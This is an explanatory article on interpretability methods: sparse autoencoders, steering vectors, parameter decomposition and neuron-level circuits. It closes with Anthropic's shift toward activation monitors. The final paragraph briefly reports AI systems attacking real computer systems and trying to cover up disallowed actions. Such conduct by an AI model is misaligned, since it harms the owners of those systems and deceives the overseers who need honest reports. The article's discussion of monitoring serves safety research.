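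$$\hat x = W_{dec}\,\mathrm{ReLU}(W_{enc}\,x + b_{enc}) + b_{dec}$$

The columns of $W_{dec}$ form the list, and the ReLU output gives the amount of each column in the sum. Training favours sums that reproduce $x$ using few columns. Researchers call each column a feature, read the texts on which it is active, and try to label it, for example as "legal language".

### Features of the activations or features of the model

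In 2025, some researchers who prefer to study weights objected that this method finds features of the activations, which need not be features of the model. A good autoencoder concisely describes the statistical structure of activations, but later layers may use only some of it or divide it up differently.

One of their examples is an MLP with ten hidden neurons that takes a number $x$ and returns roughly $x^2$. Suppose the neurons compute $\mathrm{ReLU}(x)$, $\mathrm{ReLU}(x-1)$ and so on up to $\mathrm{ReLU}(x-9)$, and the output projection is the row (1, 2, 2, …, 2). The output is exactly $x^2$ for whole numbers from 0 to 10 and slightly too high between them.

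| $x$ | First four activations (the other six are 0) | Output with (1, 2, 2, 2, …) | Output with (1, 6, 12, 18, …) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1, 0, 0, 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 2, 1, 0, 0 | 4 | 8 |
| 3 | 3, 2, 1, 0 | 9 | 27 |
| 4 | 4, 3, 2, 1 | 16 | 64 |

The output projection uses only one direction of the ten-dimensional space, and the activations don't determine which one. The last column shows this with a network that has the same neurons but a different output projection, and computes cubes. The two networks have identical hidden activations on every input, so an autoencoder trained on those activations would find the same features in both.

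In this case the right direction is easy to find from the output projection, which has only one row. It is harder to find in a realistic layer, which might have 40,000 neurons that compute 80,000 such functions, each using ten neurons, and write the results to a residual stream of 10,000 numbers. The functions share neurons, and only one direction matters for each. An autoencoder could return many directions that are active on related text and look meaningful but don't match anything the next layer uses.

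An autoencoder can also merge properties that the model keeps separate. Suppose the activations represent red and blue squares and circles, and later layers use colour and shape separately. An autoencoder with four features will learn one for each combination, such as "blue square", because then only one feature is active at a time instead of two.

These examples show how the method can fail, but not how often it does. They apply less to transcoders, which use a wide, sparse layer of their own to learn to predict an MLP layer's output from its input. A transcoder trained on the squaring network would therefore have to learn the squaring function.

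Supporters of activation-based work can reply that nobody can judge a model's safety from its weights without knowing what the inputs mean. The squaring network is harmless if $x$ is the side of a field, but dangerous if $x$ is a patient's weight and the output is a drug dose that should rise in proportion. Olah's point that we can understand a weight only through the two activations it connects leads to the same conclusion. The reply is correct, and it means that a weight-based analysis needs data too. But it doesn't justify studying one layer's activations in isolation, because the squaring and cubing networks also receive the same inputs.

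### Behaviour does not pick out one steering vector

A similar doubt applies to steering. If adding a vector makes a model more formal, it is tempting to conclude that the vector is how the model represents formality. Venkatesh and Kurapath (2026), in *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models*, argue that behaviour alone can't support this. For a small vector $v$, steering changes the model's output scores by about $Jv$, where the matrix $J$ contains the slope of each score with respect to each number in the activation. If there is a vector $v_0$ with $Jv_0 = 0$, then

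$$J(v + v_0) = Jv$$

and the two vectors $v$ and $v + v_0$ steer the model equally. Suppose there is only one score and $J$ is the row (1, 1, 0). The vectors (2, 0, 0), (0, 2, 0) and (1, 1, 5) all raise the score by 2, although the first two are perpendicular.

The algebra is sound, but how far it applies to real models is less clear. $J$ changes from prompt to prompt, so a $v_0$ with no effect on one prompt may have one on another. A model also has many more output scores than numbers in its residual stream, so a $v_0$ with exactly no effect may not exist. Venkatesh and Kurapath therefore rely on many directions having almost no effect. They estimated how many such directions there are from those in which activations hardly vary, but acknowledge that they did not check whether these are the same directions.

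They also tested the idea on five traits, including politeness and truthfulness, in Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 3B. Adding a random perpendicular vector to the steering vector hardly changed how classifiers rated the text. The average difference was 0.12 standard deviations in Llama and 0.13 in Qwen.

However, the models' output scores did change. When the extra vector was as long as the steering vector, it moved Qwen's scores 85% to 105% as far as steering had, and Llama's 54% to 84% as far. Venkatesh and Kurapath point out that replacing the steering vector with a random one moved the scores further still. In Qwen, the change from the extra vector was only 67% to 73% as large. But one would expect about 71% even if the extra direction were as effective as any other, because swapping a vector for a perpendicular one of the same length is a change $\sqrt{2}$ times as long as adding the perpendicular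 one.

So the extra vectors changed what the model wrote without changing the trait much. This still supports the narrower claim that more than one direction can score well for the same trait. The rank-one adapter for misalignment is also consistent with this claim, since its vector was nearly perpendicular to the direction taken from activations.

Behaviour doesn't determine the weights either, because one can rotate the residual stream, along with the matrices that read from it and write to it, without changing the behaviour. Someone who has the model can read the weights directly, but it is hard to decide how to divide them into parts.

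### Dividing up the weights

Parameter decomposition tries to do this. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues, 2026) built on two earlier versions. Attribution-based parameter decomposition wrote a network's weights as a sum of components, each a full set of weights, so storing one component took as much memory as storing the whole model. Stochastic parameter decomposition reduced the memory needed by splitting each matrix separately into rank-one pieces, and it removed pieces at random to find out which ones are needed for a given input. Researchers had tried these methods mostly on toy models. The new version, adversarial parameter decomposition (VPD), was the first to take apart a complete language model.

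VPD writes each weight matrix as

$$W = \sum_c u_c v_c^\top + \Delta$$

Each term $u_c v_c^\top$ is a subcomponent. Like a rank-one adapter, it reads its input along $v_c$ and writes along $u_c$. $\Delta$ is the part of the matrix that the subcomponents leave out, and training keeps it small. The matrix can have more subcomponents than rows or columns, so it can have separate parts for more functions than it has dimensions.

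An output projection already splits this way into one term per neuron, where $u_c$ is the neuron's column and $v_c$ picks out that neuron. VPD allows $v_c$ to be any pattern across the neurons, much like a key in the version of the memory view that treats the whole matrix as the memory.

The subcomponents should add up to the original weights, but many splits do, so training has to favour the useful ones. The model should need only a few subcomponents on any input, and removing any combination of the others, wholly or partly, should not change the output. Each subcomponent should also be simple; otherwise the whole model could count as a single subcomponent.

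A second network estimates how much the model needs each subcomponent at each token, as a number $g_c$ between 0 and 1. VPD then runs the model with altered weights

$$W' = \sum_c m_c\,u_c v_c^\top, \qquad g_c \le m_c \le 1$$

leaving aside $\Delta$, which it also scales up and down. A subcomponent with $g_c = 1$ stays as it is, while one with $g_c = 0$ can have any strength from nothing to full. Training penalises high values of $g_c$ and any change in the model's output. It adds a further penalty for subcomponents that the model needs often, because some rank-one pieces otherwise combined two unrelated functions, one for positive inputs along $v_c$ and one for negative inputs.

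### Why the removals are adversarial

VPD has to check the output with any combination of the unneeded subcomponents removed, because removing them all at once is too weak a test. A decomposition could pass that test with a separate subcomponent for every training text, each giving the right output for its own text. This would be a lookup table with no connection to how the model works. It fails when some of the supposedly unneeded subcomponents stay on, because they interfere with the output.

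There are far too many combinations to try, and random ones can miss serious failures. Suppose 100 subcomponents count as unneeded on some input, but 50 of them each add 0.1 to a token's score and the other 50 each subtract 0.1, so their effects cancel. If each gets a random strength between 0 and 1, the score typically changes by about 0.3. Removing only the 50 that subtract raises it by 5. VPD uses gradient ascent to search for strengths that change the output as much as possible, then trains the decomposition to withstand them.

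### A test on a small language model

Bushnaq and colleagues decomposed a four-layer model with 67 million weights. The decomposition allowed up to 38,912 subcomponents across the model's 24 attention and MLP matrices, and used about 10,000. The model needed an average of 205 of these per token.

| Weights used | Loss | Share of training after which the original model had this loss |
|---|---|---|
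| Original model | 2.71 | 100% |
| All subcomponents, without $\Delta$ | 2.72 | 82.4% |
| Needed subcomponents, plus random amounts of the others | 2.84 | 26.9% |
| Needed subcomponents only | 2.94 | 11.8% |

With about 2% of its subcomponents, the model performs about as well as it would have after roughly an eighth of its training. This is a real loss of ability, but an autoencoder with 16 million features recovered performance equivalent to only 10% of GPT-4's training when it replaced a single layer of that model.

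The decomposition is much less robust when a search chooses which "unneeded" subcomponents to remove so as to do the most harm. After 20 steps of search, the KL divergence from the original output was 0.83. After 320 steps it was 40.2, compared with 67.2 for setting every matrix to zero. Removing some combinations of these subcomponents therefore still severely damages the model's output. Bushnaq and colleagues argue that requiring complete robustness would be too strict, because a search can exploit tiny accidental effects that would never matter in practice, but they don't know how much robustness is enough.

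They also compared VPD with transcoders, including cross-layer transcoders, whose features can write to several layers at once. Each method replaced all four MLP layers. For the same number of active parts, VPD raised the loss less than the transcoders did, under each of three ways of counting the parts. But VPD trains on the model's final output, while transcoders usually train on the output of each layer. With matching objectives, VPD no longer had a clear lead.

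VPD's advantage in avoiding feature splitting seems more important. A larger transcoder tends to split a general feature into narrower ones, so the number of features in use depends on the size the researcher chooses. When Bushnaq and colleagues gave VPD room for eight times as many subcomponents, the number in use hardly changed, as one would hope if the subcomponents belong to the model. A language model rated VPD's subcomponents about as coherent as the features of ordinary transcoders.

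Some parts of the output projections were clearly specialised. For text beginning "< u, v", the model gave the closing angle bracket a probability of 0.547. Removing one subcomponent from the layer 3 output projection lowered this to 0.158, removing one from layer 2 lowered it to 0.243, and removing both lowered it to 0.046. The model then still predicted a closing symbol but favoured other kinds, such as a round bracket, so these subcomponents seem to determine which kind of bracket comes next. The attention subcomponents, by contrast, were mostly spread over several heads, which suggests that single heads are often the wrong unit to study.

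### Editing emoticons by hand

If the subcomponents are real parts of the model, we should be able to change one and predict the result. Bushnaq and colleagues chose a subcomponent in the layer-2 output projection that was active on the first character of emoticons such as ":)" but not on colons in other text. They kept its reading direction $v_c$ and replaced its writing direction $u_c$ with one that raises the score of the letter "o". The model then tended to complete emoticons as surprised faces, ":o".

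This is a rank-one edit to an output projection, as in ROME. ROME gets its key by running the model on a chosen subject, whereas here the key came from the decomposition. The edit needed no training examples of the new behaviour.

One group of LoRA adapters on the same matrix, trained on 947 examples, did better than the hand edit both on text near the emoticons and on text in general. Adapters trained on ten examples caused less disturbance than the hand edit near the emoticons but more elsewhere. The comparison slightly favours the adapters, since the researchers used the subcomponent to find their training examples. But they also say that they picked the task because the model had a few subcomponents devoted to emoticons, so the result doesn't show that one can edit most behaviours by hand.

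VPD's main limit is scale. The larger gpt-oss model has about 1,700 times as many weights as the model the researchers decomposed. Their diagrams of how subcomponents influence one another also omit the exact calculations, so one can't compute the model's output from them. Nor is VPD purely weight-based, because the network that estimates which subcomponents are needed takes the model's activations as input. The researchers suggest, but haven't tried, decomposing only the weight changes from a fine-tune. This is promising because it might separate a switch from the conditions for using it.

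### Staying with the neurons

Autoencoders, transcoders and VPD all assume that single neurons are poor units of analysis. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) argue that earlier comparisons did not test neurons fairly because they used the coordinates of the MLP's output, which have no special status. Arora and colleagues used the hidden activations instead.

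They looked for the smallest set of neurons, or circuit, that makes Llama 3.1 8B choose "are" rather than "is" after "The parents". To test a circuit $C$, they set every neuron outside it to its average activation and measured how far the right verb still beat the wrong one:

$$\text{faithfulness} = \frac{m(C) - m(\varnothing)}{m(M) - m(\varnothing)}$$

$m$ is the difference between the two verbs' scores, $M$ is the complete model, and $\varnothing$ is the model with every neuron set to its average value. If $m$ is 4 in the complete model, 0 with every neuron averaged, and 3.6 with only the circuit intact, faithfulness is 0.9.

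Circuits of hidden neurons were about 100 times smaller than circuits made from the coordinates of the MLP output. With a better method for ranking neurons, about 200 were enough for nearly perfect faithfulness, and setting those neurons to their averages removed nearly all of the model's preference. This matched the results from sparse autoencoders. But the averages preserve whatever the test sentences have in common, so the 200 neurons only have to supply the difference between singular and plural, not everything the model has learned about grammar.

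They also traced how the model names the capital of the state containing Dallas. Of 257 important neurons, they picked out 23 with meaningful descriptions and sorted them into groups. When they suppressed the "Texas" group, the model named the capitals of other states. Changing a group connected with the idea of a state did not change the top answer. For most of 50 such questions, adjusting a single neuron in layer 23 could switch the answer from the capital to the state. This neuron affects whether the model goes from the state to its capital, but the link between Texas and Austin must come from elsewhere, because the same neuron works for many states.

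A small circuit can still consist of neurons that each have several meanings. *Transformer Key-Value Memories Are Nearly as Interpretable as Sparse Autoencoders* compared the neurons' output columns with autoencoder and transcoder features on standard tests. In one test, a language model described each feature and predicted where it would be active. In the middle layer of Gemma 2 2B, neurons scored 0.71 and autoencoder features 0.78. Keeping only the ten most active neurons at each token raised the neurons' score to 0.77. But a model with random weights scored 0.68, so much of the score doesn't depend on what training stored.

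The human ratings in the same study are less encouraging. One of the researchers rated 50 features of each kind without knowing where they came from.

| | Surface pattern | Concept | No clear pattern |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neurons | 6 | 8 | 36 |
| Autoencoder features | 6 | 9 | 35 |
| Transcoder features | 16 | 11 | 23 |

Neurons and autoencoder features performed about equally, mainly because both performed poorly. Geva and colleagues had found a pattern for every neuron they examined, but they used an older, smaller model and a looser standard.

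The two kinds of feature also had little in common. Only 3.2% of transcoder features pointed in nearly the same direction as some neuron's column (cosine above 0.9), and for 66% the best match was below 0.3. The transcoder may have separated functions that neurons mix together, or it may have found features that the original layer doesn't use. The study's results couldn't rule out the second possibility, which is the risk raised in the 2025 argument.

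*Disentangling MLP Neuron Weights in Vocabulary Space* (2026) tries to separate the functions of a neuron using only the weights. Its method, ROTATE, starts with one of the neuron's weight vectors $w$ and rotates it to a new vector $v$. It multiplies $v$ by the model's final matrix to get a score for every token, and adjusts the rotation to minimise

$$-\lambda \log(1 + \text{kurtosis}) + 1 - \cos(v, w)$$

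Kurtosis is high when a few scores are far from the rest. If one token in 100 scores 10 and the others score 0, kurtosis is about 98, but if half score 1 and half score −1, it is 1. The first term therefore favours directions that single out a few tokens, and the second keeps $v$ close to the original neuron. ROTATE then sets aside the tokens it has found and starts again from another random rotation, so one neuron can yield several groups of tokens. The method needs no text. Its weakness is that it assumes meaningful directions favour a few tokens, which is more plausible for late layers than for early ones.

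### Large weights that do nothing useful

Reading weights without text has another risk, because some large weights have no useful function. In *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, Turner, Wu and Batson (2026) studied this at Anthropic in a one-layer transformer with 2.9 million weights. They multiplied its matrices together to get virtual weights, each of which gives the direct effect of one understandable unit on another, such as an input token's effect on an output token's score.

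Given "ACETYLCHOLIN", the model correctly predicts a final "E", but the largest virtual weight from the last token, "IN", is to "utions". Since "utions" never follows "IN" in the training data, this weight can only make predictions worse. The likely cause is cross-talk, because the model has 4,096 tokens but its residual stream has only 256 dimensions.

To find such weights, Turner, Wu and Batson measured whether removing a weight raises or lowers the loss, which they call its helpfulness. This is expensive, so they also used a cheaper estimate of how much the weight affects the output at all:

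$$\text{effectiveness} = \tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathbb{E}\big[\mathrm{Var}_p(a)\big]$$

Here $a$ is what the weight adds to each token's score, and the variance is taken under the model's probabilities $p$. If a weight adds 2 to the score of one token, its effectiveness is 0.5 when that token has a probability of 50%, but only 0.002 when the probability is 0.1%. A large weight can therefore have almost no effect if its target is never a plausible next token. The weight to "utions" was about a thousandth as effective as the best weights from "IN".

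The one-layer model had 331 million virtual weights. Removing the least effective 70% raised the loss by only 0.01, and removing 85% raised it by 0.07. The most effective weights were overwhelmingly helpful, but nearly half of a random sample were also helpful on average, which leaves tens of millions of weights to understand. Turner, Wu and Batson think a better choice of units could reduce the number, and they expect parameter decomposition to face similar interference.

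The result weakens any argument that infers a stored fact directly from a large weight. For instance, the tokens that Geva and colleagues read off a neuron's column are only those the neuron would promote if nothing else intervened.

### A change of priorities at Anthropic

The laboratories with the most experience of taking models apart have become less committed to doing it completely. Google DeepMind's interpretability team described turning from ambitious reverse-engineering to more immediate problems in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025). Lindsey (2026) announced a similar change at Anthropic in *Interpretability team priorities update*. The team there had mainly tried to split models into understandable components and explain how those components interact. It now gives more weight to work that could improve safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months.

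One reason to study activations is that newer models solve more problems without writing down their reasoning, so reading a model's text may reveal less of what it is doing. Another is that AI systems have attacked real computer systems or tried to cover up disallowed actions, and investigators wanted to know what had driven the model's decisions in those runs. Lindsey wants better monitors that inspect activations directly. Activations can differ between an honest run and a deceptive one even though the weights are the same.
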